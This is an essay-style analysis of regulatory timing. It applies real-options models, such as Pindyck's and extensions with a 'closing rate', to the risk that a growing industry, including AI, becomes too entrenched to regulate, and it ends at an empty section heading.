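# Industry entrenchment and the loss of the option to regulate

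## The option to regulate and the assumption that it stays open

Regulatory timing is the question of when a government should adopt a rule. The question is most pressing for new products and technologies. If a regulator acts in the first years, it has to guess at the harm and may impose requirements that turn out to be useless or aimed at the wrong thing. Waiting gives it more information, but harm can build up in the meantime. The option to regulate is the government's ability to adopt a rule now, later or not at all, which economists often model by analogy with financial options.

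Political economists argue that an unregulated industry gains money, employees, users and allies, any of which can make a later rule harder to adopt. This growth in political strength or public acceptance is called entrenchment. If it goes far enough, a government can lose the option to regulate while still gathering evidence. Whether that possibility is a reason not to wait depends on the reasoning and assumptions behind the case for waiting.

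### Why waiting can be worth something

Suppose a rule costs society 100, and nobody can recover the money afterwards. Its benefits are equally likely to be 200 or 40, and a study due next year will show which. The average benefit is 120, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the rule today, for an expected gain of 20. But a regulator who waits for the study can adopt the rule only if the benefits are 200. Waiting therefore gives an equal chance of gaining 100 or nothing, for an expected gain of 50. The difference of 30 is the option value, which is what the regulator gains by keeping the decision open until the study is done. The regulator should wait unless the expected harm from a year's delay is more than 30.

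The reason to wait in this example depends on three conditions. If firms could recover their compliance costs when the rule was repealed, the regulator could adopt it today and drop it next year at no loss. If the study never produced results, the regulator would learn nothing by waiting. And if the regulator could not adopt the rule next year, waiting would be worthless whatever the study found. Economists have focused mostly on irreversibility and uncertainty, and much less on the last condition.

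The idea entered environmental economics in 1974, through an article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and another by Claude Henry. Both were about irreversible damage. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, restates their conclusion that a society unsure how much harm a permanent pollutant will do should pollute less now. Later writers applied the same reasoning to the cost of regulation, where it supports caution about regulating instead. The mathematics supports postponing whichever step is harder to reverse, whether that is polluting or regulating.

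In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem for regulators that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to say what needs controlling. By the time the consequences are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and people's habits, and control is slow and expensive. Most of the detail in option-value models concerns how knowledge improves with time, rather than how control gets harder.

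### Pindyck's model

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the intuition into a rule for choosing when to regulate. His 1998 working paper, published in 2000, deals with pollution, but its reasoning also applies to other harms that accumulate and other rules that are costly to adopt.

An industry emits E tons of a pollutant a year. A fraction β of it stays in the environment and adds to a stock, which decays naturally at the rate δ. Every ton in the stock does θ dollars' worth of damage a year. The regulator can observe today's θ but not tomorrow's, because θ follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random process that finance theorists also use for share prices:

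dθ = αθ dt + σθ dz

Here α is the expected yearly growth of the damage figure θ, σ is its volatility, and dz is a random shock. A new farming technique might make the pollutant less harmful, or population growth might make it more harmful. New information arrives over time, but the future path of θ remains as unpredictable as before.

The policy ends emissions permanently, and the regulator chooses only when to adopt it. Its cost, K, is entirely sunk, meaning that no one can get it back. K includes the present value of any future spending that adopting the policy commits society to.

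Ending emissions avoids future damage with a present value of bθ, where b = βE / [(r − α)(r + δ − α)] and r is the discount rate. The policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test once bθ reaches K, or equivalently once θ reaches K/b.

Pindyck's regulator also counts something that adoption destroys. Until it adopts the policy, the government holds an option worth Aθ^γ, where A is a constant and γ is the positive root of

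½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0

Adopting the policy uses the option up. Call the adoption threshold θₐ, the level of estimated harm at which the regulator should stop waiting. At that level the option must be worth exactly what adoption yields, so Aθₐ^γ = bθₐ − K. The two values must also rise with θ at the same rate, which gives γAθₐ^γ = bθₐ; otherwise the regulator could do better by moving a little sooner or a little later. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves

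θₐ = [γ/(γ − 1)] × K/b

The bracketed factor is always greater than 1, so the regulator should wait until the harm is greater than the ordinary test requires. With a discount rate of 4 percent (r = 0.04), no expected trend in the damage (α = 0) and volatility of 20 percent a year (σ = 0.2), the equation for γ becomes 0.02γ(γ − 1) = 0.04. Then γ(γ − 1) = 2, so γ = 2, and the factor is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, which doubles the threshold.

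In Pindyck's numerical example, the industry emits 300,000 tons a year, all of which enters the environment, where the stock decays at 2 percent a year. The policy costs $2 billion. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the regulator should adopt it once damage reaches $16 per ton, but counting the value of waiting raises that threshold to $32. Current damage is $20 per ton. Adopting the policy now would avoid damage worth $2.5 billion, a gain of $0.5 billion after its cost. The option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the regulator should wait.

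The result is very sensitive to volatility. The thresholds below for σ of 0.2 and above are Pindyck's, and γ and the multiplier follow from his formula.

| Volatility (σ) | γ | Multiplier γ/(γ − 1) | Adoption threshold, $ per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite root | 1 | 16.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 32.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 3.7 | 59.71 |
| 0.6 | 1.19 | 6.3 | 101.47 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 9.9 | 158.38 |

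In the last row, the regulator should wait to act until the expected benefits of the policy are almost ten times its cost. Pindyck concludes that economists argue too much about discount rates, which plausibly lie between 2 and 5 percent in climate analysis, and too little about volatility, where the plausible range is far wider. The formula also implies that a government should wait longer when a technology's harms are harder to forecast, which makes it more important that the government can still act at the end of the wait.

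Uncertainty can favour delay even though it makes very bad outcomes likelier along with very good ones. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains why with a simplified model in which the regulator either adopts the policy today or makes a final decision in ten years, when the damage will be either $10 or $30 per ton, with equal odds. Waiting avoids spending on a policy that the government has a 50% chance of never needing, a saving that Pindyck puts at $1.330 billion in present value. Waiting also lets more pollution accumulate, at an expected cost of $1.243 billion, which leaves a net benefit from delay of $0.087 billion.

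Pindyck then spreads the outcomes further apart, to $0 and $40, keeping the average at $20. The advantage of delay rises to $0.506 billion. The good outcome drives the change. If the pollutant turns out to be harmless, a government that acted early has wasted $2 billion, and the milder the good outcome, the greater the regret. The bad outcome doesn't affect the comparison, because a government that waited would then adopt the policy anyway, ten years late. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It holds only if a government that waited can still adopt the policy after bad news.

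### Two irreversibilities, and a third that the model leaves out

Pindyck stresses that his model contains two kinds of irreversibility with opposite effects. The policy's sunk cost is a reason to wait, while lasting damage is a reason to act, since pollution that enters the environment during the wait stays there. The second effect is stronger when the decay rate δ is lower. If the pollutant never decayed, the threshold in the main example would drop from $32 to about $21, barely above current damage. In the ten-year example, lowering the decay rate from 2 percent to 1 percent is enough to make immediate adoption better than waiting, by $0.162 billion.

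So as long as the policy cost is fully sunk, the model implies that more uncertainty means more delay, though it does not always imply delay. Pindyck concedes that assuming a fully sunk cost may be extreme, and in the 2001 paper he begins to relax this assumption by letting the government recover part of K if it later repeals the policy. The larger the recoverable part, the weaker the reason to wait. He also tries a version in which the regulator can tighten the policy in steps. In that version, a government may well start with a partial cut and go further as the damage figure rises, but each further step must still clear the ordinary threshold times γ/(γ − 1).

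Losing the option to regulate would be another kind of irreversibility, which these equations do not include. Pindyck's regulator chooses the best date to adopt the policy, with no deadline. The equation for the value of waiting has terms for the continuing damage, the growth of the pollutant stock, and the drift and volatility of θ, but none for the chance that the government later becomes unable to adopt the policy. The option is worth Aθ^γ, which depends on the current damage but not on the date, so an option held for thirty years is worth as much as a new one at the same level of damage. Pindyck writes that policy adoption "is rarely a now or never proposition", and in his 2001 summary of the earlier model he states that a government can adopt the policy at any time.

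Politics comes up once in the 1998 paper, where Pindyck defends the assumption that a policy is adopted only once. He points out that consensus on a major environmental policy is hard to reach, so frequent revision is unlikely. That is surely right, but the same difficulty could stop a government from adopting the policy at all, and could get worse while the government waits. A modeller can allow for this by adding a yearly rate at which the option closes, which changes the threshold. Firms may also help close the option. A Bocconi University article on the timing of regulation gives the example of companies that integrate their platforms after a merger, which makes later intervention harder.

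### From pollution policy to lawmaking

Legal scholars soon adopted this reasoning. Baird and Morrison (1999), in *Optimal Timing and Legal Decisionmaking*, applied it to bankruptcy, where a judge has to decide when to shut down a failing firm. A judge who only compares the firm's liquidation value with its expected earnings will shut it down too soon. They suggested that the framework could also help in understanding rule making by government agencies.

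In 2004, Parisi, Fon and Ghei modelled a new law as an investment. Lawmakers incur an upfront cost that they cannot recover if the law proves ineffective, the benefits are uncertain, and lawmakers can choose when to act. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list the conditions under which this model favours delay: the lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is growing over time, and its immediate benefits are small. The last condition is easy to forget when people cite the value of waiting in general terms, but a rule that would do a great deal of good in its first year does not meet it.

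Parisi, Fon and Ghei also extend the basic model in two ways. One lets the law itself generate information, which weakens the case for delay because a government can learn by regulating as well as by watching. The other adds political time preference, the weight lawmakers give to near results relative to distant ones. Its effect depends on when lawmakers get credit for a law. They have a reason to delay, apart from learning, if the law would hurt them politically this year while its benefits go to their successors, but they have a reason to hurry if passing it wins votes. Political time preference therefore affects lawmakers' willingness to regulate rather than their ability to do so.

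Fagan and Khan get closer to the danger of waiting too long. In their own model, a crisis may strike at a random date and becomes more likely as time passes. A rule already in force reduces the harm, but a rule that arrives after the crisis is too late. They also let citizens take precautions that make the rule more effective, and find that lawmakers should then act earlier, because people prepare less for a rule that is far off. But the cost of passing the rule is fixed, which they attribute to the constitution and the prevailing political environment. Waiting can be ruinous in this model if the crisis comes first, but it never makes the rule harder to pass.

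Official guidance in the United States also allows for option reasoning. Circular A-4 is the guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget on how federal agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of their rules. *Draft Circular A-4* (2023) said that agencies might find it useful to analyse a rule as an option, especially where irreversibility matters, as with an endangered species, or where the timing of economic developments is central. It also warned that delaying a rule may be especially costly when the rule protects against irreversible harm, so the draft covers both of Pindyck's irreversibilities.

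*Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (Rinehart 2023), a public comment for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, called for much wider use of the method. Will Rinehart mainly argued that irreversibility is a feature of regulation generally and has little to do with endangered species, because governments seldom repeal rules. He cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never changed since their adoption. This is weaker evidence of inertia than it looks, since a rule may stay unchanged because it works. To the extent that the figure does show inertia, the same inertia also preserves the absence of a rule, because political systems tend to leave existing law as it is, whoever benefits. Rinehart added that option value does not oblige anyone to wait, because the expected value of a rule can exceed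 the value of delay.

The budget office issued its final circular in November 2023, and it lasted little more than a year. In Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), the White House instructed the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version.

### The case for waiting on AI

Four days after that order, Rinehart (2025) applied the argument to artificial intelligence in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The paper starts from what technology-policy writers call the pacing problem, in which technology moves faster than law and the gap between them widens. Rinehart thinks that in a young market it is often better to leave this gap open for a while and see where problems arise, though most people who notice the gap want to close it. Regulators can act now or keep their authority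 in reserve until they have new information, a choice he calls a regulatory real option. A rule adopted today therefore has to be worth more than the flexibility it uses up.

His most important addition is that many rules already apply to AI during the wait, though people who worry about the pacing problem tend to assume there are none. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI. There are also powers over consumer protection and product recalls, a large body of cases on algorithmic discrimination, an open investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, and a series of lawsuits. A new statute is only one way to govern a technology, and in his view often the least efficient one in a fast-moving industry.

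In Pindyck's ten-year example, the argument for acting now rests on the damage that accumulates during the delay. If existing law already prevents or compensates much of that damage, a new rule adds less and waiting does less harm. Regulating now also has serious drawbacks. A statute written for one generation of AI systems may fit the next one badly, and bad statutes tend to stay on the books. Firms cannot recover what they spend on compliance. Anyone who fears entrenchment also has to take seriously the risk that a hasty rule could cause it by strengthening the companies it is supposed to restrain. The Office of Management and Budget draft cautions that licensing requirements meant to improve safety can keep new firms out and let incumbents charge more.

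The argument applies better to some kinds of harm than to others. Discrimination suits and consumer cases mostly begin after someone has been harmed and complained. That works tolerably well for harms that show up early, in small doses, and that money can repair, but less well for harms that stay hidden until they are large. Rinehart responds briefly that speculative risks belong with the federal government rather than hurried state legislatures, and that for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, detection is more important than prevention. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, also treat AI regulation as an investment with options attached, but reach a different conclusion. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be near-existential. The options they want to preserve include expanding, revising or abandoning a rule as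 well as delaying it. On that view, a government can adopt a rule early and stay flexible by being willing to reopen it.

The phrase about authority held in reserve fits an agency with a statute behind it better than it fits a legislature. The Federal Trade Commission can bring a case next year under the powers it has this year, so it loses little by waiting. But Rinehart is writing about the value of not passing AI bills, and a legislature that rejects a bill gains no authority over the things that only the bill would have covered. It would have to assemble a majority later, against an industry with whatever size and influence it had by then. Detecting a danger helps a government only if it can still pass a rule afterwards, and Rinehart doesn't estimate how likely that is.

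## What changes when the option can expire

In Pindyck's model, the regulator can always adopt the policy later. If that option can expire, waiting is worth less, and a two-period example shows how much less.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology is harmful with probability 0.4 and harmless otherwise. If it is harmful, it will do 200 of damage unless it is regulated. A rule has an unrecoverable cost of 60 and prevents any damage that has not yet happened. A government that adopts the rule now has an expected gain of 0.4 × 200 − 60 = 20.

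A government that waits will learn for certain whether the technology is harmful, but a tenth of the damage happens in the meantime. If the technology is harmful, adopting the rule at that point would prevent 180 of damage at a cost of 60, for a gain of 120. The chance of harm is 0.4, so if s is the chance that the government can still adopt the rule, waiting is worth 0.4 × s × 120 = 48s.

If the option to regulate never expires, s is 1 and waiting is worth 48, more than twice as much as acting now. Waiting remains the better choice as long as s is above 20/48, or about 0.42. So the government can run a better-than-even risk of losing the option and still be right to wait. The break-even chance depends heavily on how likely the harm is:

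| Probability of harm | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −20 | 24s | always |
| 0.3 | 0 | 36s | s is above 0 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 48s | s is above 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60s | s is above 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 72s | s is above 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 90s | never |

When the probability of harm is above 0.75, the government should act even if the option to regulate later is certain not to expire, because the damage done while waiting outweighs the benefit of the information gained. The risk of expiry can change the decision only when the probability of harm is between 0.3 and 0.75.

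At a probability of 0.2, acting now loses 20 on average. Waiting is worth 24s, which is never negative, so the government should not adopt the rule even if it is certain to lose the option tomorrow. An expiring option alone never justifies a rule that fails the plain cost-benefit test, but it can justify a cheaper step that keeps the option open. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.75 is worth 6 in this case, so a government could reasonably spend up to 6 on doing so.

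The relevant s is the chance of adopting the rule if the technology proves harmful. If it proves harmless, the government loses nothing by being unable to adopt a rule it doesn't need. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.4 again, and the government would keep the option with probability 0.9 if the technology is harmless but only 0.3 if it is harmful, perhaps because the harmful features are also the profitable ones. The government should then act now because 0.3 is below 0.42, even though its overall chance of keeping the option is 0.66.

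The same mistake can also make a government act too soon. If visible harm would turn voters against the industry, the chance of being able to regulate later might be 0.8 in the harmful case and 0.1 in the harmless one. The overall chance is then only 0.38, but waiting is still right. Figures on how often legislatures pass bills against large industries mix the two cases, so they are a poor guide to s.

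### Adding a closing rate

In a continuous-time model, a closing rate, λ, replaces s. It is the yearly rate at which the government loses the option to regulate. If λ is 0.10, the option has just under a 10 percent chance of closing in the coming year and lasts ten years on average.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed how to value an option that can expire at random. They wrote mostly about firms deciding when to build, but they open with a government considering a canal through the Everglades and note that the same analysis applies to public cost-benefit decisions. In one version of their model, the project's value can suddenly drop to zero, for instance because a rival brings out a better product. The usual formula for the option still holds if λ, the probability of such a drop per unit of time, is added to the discount rate. The investor then discounts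 the future payoff for both the delay and the risk that the opportunity disappears first.

The same change works in Pindyck's model. His adoption threshold is K/b, the level of damage at which the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, times γ/(γ − 1). With a closing rate, the equation for γ becomes

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − (r + λ) = 0

A higher λ raises γ, which lowers the multiplier. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no expected trend in the damage, volatility of 20 percent and λ = 0.10, the equation becomes 0.02γ(γ − 1) = 0.14. That gives γ ≈ 3.19 and a multiplier of about 1.46, compared with 2 when λ = 0.

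The table below applies this formula to Pindyck's pollution example, where K/b is $16 per ton. The rows with a positive λ are new calculations that neither Pindyck nor McDonald and Siegel published.

| Closing rate λ | Average life of the option | Multiplier, σ = 0.2 | Threshold, σ = 0.2, $ per ton | Multiplier, σ = 0.4 | Multiplier, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 2.00 | 32.00 | 3.73 | 9.90 |
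| 0.05 | 20 years | 1.60 | 25.53 | 2.49 | 5.37 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 1.46 | 23.30 | 2.09 | 4.04 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 1.30 | 20.79 | 1.68 | 2.74 |
| 1.00 | 1 year | 1.15 | 18.38 | 1.32 | 1.73 |

The multiplier falls toward 1 as λ rises but never below it, so here too a government should not adopt a rule that fails the ordinary test just because it may lose the chance to adopt it later.

Current damage in the example is $20 per ton, and acting now would gain $0.5 billion. With a closing rate of 10 percent a year, the option to act later is worth $0.56 billion, down from $0.78 billion, so waiting is still slightly better. The recommendation changes once the closing rate λ reaches 0.36, at which point the option lasts less than three years on average. Overturning a recommendation to wait on these grounds therefore requires some evidence of how fast the option is closing, not just the possibility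 that it could close.

The risk that the option closes matters most when uncertainty is greatest. At a volatility of 80 percent, a closing rate of 10 percent cuts the multiplier from almost 10 to about 4. The original formula recommends long delays for unpredictable harms. Those delays get their value from holding the option for many years, and a closing rate makes that unlikely.

Raising the closing rate λ has the opposite effect on the threshold from raising the discount rate. Pindyck finds that raising the discount rate from 4 to 6 percent increases the threshold from $32 to $56.56, because the policy's future benefits then count for less. A higher λ lowers the threshold because it applies only to the option and doesn't reduce the benefits of an adopted policy, assuming the policy stays in force.

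### Whether an early rule lasts

That assumption is doubtful in politics. An industry that becomes strong enough to block a new rule may also be strong enough to repeal an old one.

In the two-period example with a harm probability of 0.4, let q be the chance that a rule adopted now survives once the industry is stronger. The rule prevents the first 20 of damage in any case, but the remaining 180 only if it survives. Acting now is then worth 0.4 × (20 + 180q) − 60 = 72q − 52. If q is below about 0.72, the early rule loses money on average, however small the chance of adopting one later. If that later chance, s, is 0.2, waiting is worth 9.6, and acting early is better only if q is above about 0.86.

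If repealing a rule is as easy as blocking one, so that q equals s, acting early is never better than waiting. The argument for regulating before entrenchment therefore depends on q and s being different. Its supporters need to explain why a lobby that could block a bill ten years from now could not get the same provisions repealed if they were already law.

The continuous model is just as sensitive. If an adopted policy faces a risk of permanent repeal of about 1.5 percent a year, the ordinary threshold in the pollution example rises from $16 to $22. The adoption threshold then returns to $32, which cancels the entire effect of a 10 percent closing rate. This calculation treats the full cost of the policy as sunk. If firms could stop paying when the rule was repealed, the risk of repeal would weaken the case for early action less.

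There are good reasons to expect a gap. Status quo bias protects whatever law exists, so the committees and vetoes that help an industry stop a bill also help defenders of a statute stop its repeal. A rule can also create its own supporters. *Regulatory Fog* (Warren and Wilkening, 2010) summarises a model by Coate and Morris in which firms invest to benefit from a policy, which gives them more reason to press to keep it. It also cites work by Zhao and Kling, who add a cost of changing policy to Pindyck's model and find that policies then change more slowly.

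Warren and Wilkening add an explanation of why rules persist that doesn't depend on lobbying. In their model, a producer may or may not have a reason to pollute, and this changes from time to time. The regulator can tell which case holds by looking at the pollution, but only when there is no rule, because under a rule the producer is clean either way. To find out whether a rule is still needed, the regulator has to lift it and risk the damage, which it does only when it thinks the producer is unlikely enough to have a reason to pollute. Even a purely public-spirited regulator will therefore keep rules longer than it would with full information. Small trials of deregulation help if they are cheap and informative.

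Their main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares, routes and entry in the US airline industry from 1938 until deregulation in 1978. The Board had no power over flights within a single state. Studies from 1965 onwards found that flying from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost less than half as much as flying a similar distance from Boston to Washington, with no noticeable increase in risk or delay. A Senate subcommittee spent a day on that comparison in 1975. Without those unregulated routes, Congress would have known much less about what deregulation would do.

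These rules lasted forty years, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an early rule to last, but Warren and Wilkening regard them as extremely inefficient. The cost of 60 in the two-period example has to include the risk that a mistaken rule will be hard to remove. The higher that cost, the more likely harm must be for acting early to make sense.

### Closing rates that change, and options that return

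A small industry usually has less political influence than a large one, so a constant closing rate describes entrenchment poorly. Suppose λ starts at 2 percent a year and doubles every two years. The government then has a 76 percent chance of still having the option after five years, but only a 17 percent chance after ten. If λ had stayed at 2 percent, the chance after ten years would have been 82 percent. When λ rises like this, each year of waiting carries a higher risk of losing the option than the year before, so how easily a government could have legislated in the first year is a poor guide to how easily it could in the tenth.

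In that case, the adoption threshold falls as the industry grows and no longer has a simple formula. *The Value and Timing of Shared Real Options with Random Maturity* (Pereira and Armada, 2003) studies a related problem in business. Several companies share an opportunity to enter a market with room for only a fixed number of them. They arrive at random, and the option disappears when the last place fills. The time left therefore depends on how many have already entered.

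McDonald and Siegel also assume that the loss of the option is unrelated to the project's value. This is unlikely to hold for regulation. If growth makes an industry both more harmful and more influential, the government tends to lose the option when it is most valuable, and the table above overstates the case for waiting. The table understates that case if severe harm makes voters demand a rule.

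A disaster, a lawsuit or an election can reopen the option after it has closed, and several industries have come under strict rules long after they matured. Nishihara (2019), in *Real options with illiquidity of exercise opportunities*, derived an exact investment threshold for a firm that can invest in a boom but not in a bust, where booms and busts end at random. If a boom stands for a period when the government can adopt the rule, the same formula applies to an option to regulate that can close and reopen.

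With a closing rate of 10 percent and the other numbers from the pollution example, the multiplier is 1.46 if the option never returns. It rises to 1.61 if closures last 50 years on average, 1.73 if they average 20 years, and 1.83 if they average ten, which is close to the original 2. Even slow reopening restores much of the case for waiting. At a 4 percent discount rate, a fixed benefit that arrives at a random date, on average 20 years away, is worth 56 percent as much as the same benefit received today.

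These numbers fit harms that build up gradually. They are much less reassuring if the main danger is a single catastrophe that could happen while the option is closed. If the catastrophe is what reopens the option, the government regains the power to regulate after most of the damage is done.

Nishihara also asks whether a firm with only occasional opportunities should accept an inferior project. Legislators face a similar question when the bill in front of them is worse than the one they want. In his model, the less often good projects come along, the worse the project a firm should be willing to accept. Suppose the discount rate is 4 percent, the benefits have no trend, and the poor bill costs at least as much as the good one. If a chance to pass the good bill comes once a decade on average, legislators should always reject a bill with less than about 71 percent of the good bill's benefits.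 If the chance comes once in 50 years, that minimum falls to a third. Above the minimum, they should accept the poor bill if the harm is serious enough.

### Political power in models of technology regulation

Economists have also built models of regulating new technologies whose harms are unknown. The models differ mainly in what people cannot undo and how they learn about the harms.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe two of these models. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the best regulation when information becomes public over time, whatever firms and regulators do. Joshua Gans builds on their model but assumes that society learns only if someone adopts the technology. A government that bans the technology early and waits therefore loses no information in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but in Gans's the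 ban stops the learning, much as the airline rules did on the routes they covered. As Koh and Sanguanmoo describe them, neither model has a regulator whose political power changes.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model, a firm learns more than the regulator does and prefers more development than is good for society. Research is irreversible, because once people have learnt to build bombs, they will always know how. The regulator looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over everything the firm might learn. That policy charges the firm a fixed fee to take part, adds no further charge for additional research, and sets a hard quota on total research.

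Below the quota, the policy distorts the firm's decisions as little as possible, so if the firm learns something bad enough to make it stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The quota guards against what the paper calls weak optimism, where a period without disasters can make a firm just hopeful enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Under many policies without a quota, such as a simple tax on each unit of research, the possible loss has no limit. If the regulator also learns, it can move the quota as its beliefs change. Its power to enforce the quota stays the same throughout, although a firm near the limit may well have more influence than at the start.

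In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies this kind of analysis to frontier AI, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. A lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay the technology by no more than 12 months, a limit that represents the country's lead over a rival. The deadline limits how long the regulator may hold the lab back, but the regulator never loses the power to do so.

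In Gan's main policy, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. At the lowest safety productivity for which the policy can meet both of its guarantees, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. These estimates rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The regulator commits to the rule in advance, but development can take up to 30 months. Because computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, the regulator may have to enforce the rule on a lab with 32 times its original computing power.

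*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) comes closer to the political problem. In its model, society learns both by using the technology and by letting time pass, and the level of the technology can only go up. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that a regulator who cannot bind itself in advance would still follow later and that keeps its worst-case guarantee when the regulator knows neither what the firm wants nor what it will learn. Other policies can fail because the regulator loses its incentive to follow through as the technology advances.

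That test checks whether the regulator would want to impose the next cap, assuming that it can. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge in their closing discussion that policy action may never come, even if warranted, but they leave this possibility out of their proofs. Their model also omits any effect of the industry's growth on the regulator's power, which is central to the economist Steven Callander's argument about entrenchment.

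Such an effect could make a speed limit more valuable, since a slower-growing industry might gain influence more slowly. But an adaptive limit needs a new decision each time the evidence changes, so it matters a lot what happens if the regulator can no longer make one. If the last cap stays in force, the industry has to overcome status quo bias to change the law, but if the cap lapses, the industry only has to block the next one.

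## Why an industry's growth could end the chance to regulate

The closing rate λ is only an assumption in these calculations, but political economists have a theory of why it might be above zero and might rise over time. In this theory, an industry gains resources as it grows, uses them to influence officials, and so blocks rules the officials would otherwise adopt. Each step is plausible but can fail, and some well-known theories of regulation predict a different result.

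### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

The theory rests on the economist Mancur Olson's work, especially *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many political scientists before him thought that competing interest groups produced fairly reasonable policies. In 1908 Arthur Bentley gave the example of a town where a few owners of heavy wagons were ruining the roads. Because the taxpayers far outnumbered the owners, Bentley thought they would eventually make the owners fit wider tyres, even if many taxpayers never heard of the dispute.

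Olson objected that no single taxpayer has much reason to act, because a successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including people who contributed nothing. He gives the arithmetic in *collective action* (2008), an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million.

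If a rule saved a million people $10 each and cost five firms $1 million each, the public would gain twice what the firms lost. But each firm could spend several hundred thousand dollars defeating the rule and still save money, while nobody else would have reason to spend more than $10 supporting it.

Large groups can sometimes solve this problem by offering members something that outsiders can't get. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with journals and help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Firms in a concentrated industry can often organise without such inducements because there are so few of them. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. A single large firm with an interest of its own doesn't need to organise with anyone.

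Growth can make an industry easier or harder to organise. If the existing firms get bigger, each has more at stake and more to spend on lobbying. If hundreds of new firms enter, each gets a smaller share of the benefit from any political victory and has more reason to leave the lobbying to others, so an industry could multiply its revenue and still become harder to organise. Entrenchment should therefore be faster where growth goes to a handful of firms.

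Organising also takes time, even for groups that eventually manage it, so there is some reason to expect a regulatory window in an industry's early years. Olson thought that an organised industry has disproportionate power over matters that concern mainly itself, because it is usually the only organised group involved. On questions that divide the whole country, it also faces trade unions and other large organisations, and he pointed out that American business had failed to stop the spread of social-welfare laws and progressive taxation. By this reasoning, an industry's growth is a bigger threat to technical rules that few people notice than to rules at the centre of a national debate.

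### A race between learning and influence

In *Regulating AI* (2025), Steven Callander of Stanford's business school applies Olson's reasoning to artificial intelligence. He argues that if a technology is stable and well understood, a government can adopt the best rules before the industry becomes powerful. With a new technology, the government faces the Collingridge dilemma, because the industry may be too strong to regulate by the time officials know what the rules should be. Callander describes this as a race between policymakers and the rise of a new interest group.

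Like Gans, Callander assumes that society learns about harms mainly by using the technology, so faster growth brings faster learning. But in his account, growth also gives the industry political power. Gans considers one case in which society can reverse its adoption of AI and another in which it can't. In Callander's account, the government starts with the power to reverse adoption and gradually loses it as the industry grows. Switching the technology off may remain technically easy, but officials can no longer get the order approved.

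The connection between growth and lost authority runs through elections. Politicians want votes, and they can safely ignore people who don't know about an issue or wouldn't change their vote over it. They pay attention to groups that can deliver votes, directly or indirectly. Callander lists four things that determine how many votes an industry can deliver:

- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry or its value chain.
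- **Message:** how sympathetic the public is to the industry.
- **Money:** what the industry can spend on politics.
- **Coverage:** where its voters live, given the electoral system.

Commercial success doesn't give every industry the same political influence. A very valuable company with a small staff in one city has plenty of money, but its employees cast few votes, all in one place. A less profitable industry with plants in many closely fought districts could have more influence. Callander's example of rapid political growth is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

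In this account, the government's learning and the industry's influence both come from the industry's growth, so slowing that growth doesn't necessarily help the government. Suppose officials need to observe ten million users before they understand a product's harms, but the industry can block a rule once it has five million. However slowly the industry grows, it will be able to block a rule before officials know whether they need one. The government can act in time only if it learns more from each user or if each user brings the industry less influence. Callander's proposals mostly try to weaken the connection between market power and political power. Slower growth would help if officials could also learn in other ways, such as through laboratory tests.

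Growth could also leave regulators with fewer technical designs to choose from. The first firms in a market are usually the first to gain political influence, and they can use it against competitors as well as the government. If a newcomer with a different technical approach threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers therefore have a reason to copy the established approach to avoid becoming a target, and the industry can become locked into whatever its first firms happened to try. Callander regards this as pure waste, unlike the lock-in that occurs when producers improve at a method through practice. A government that later wanted to require a safer design might find that nobody had developed one.

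Callander makes this argument in words, without a mathematical model. He doesn't estimate how quickly officials learn or how quickly an industry gains power, so a government can't use his argument to determine whether the closing rate is 1 percent a year or 40 percent. The difference matters because in Pindyck's pollution example, the advice to wait changed only when the rate reached 36 percent.

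### How evidence requirements lengthen the wait

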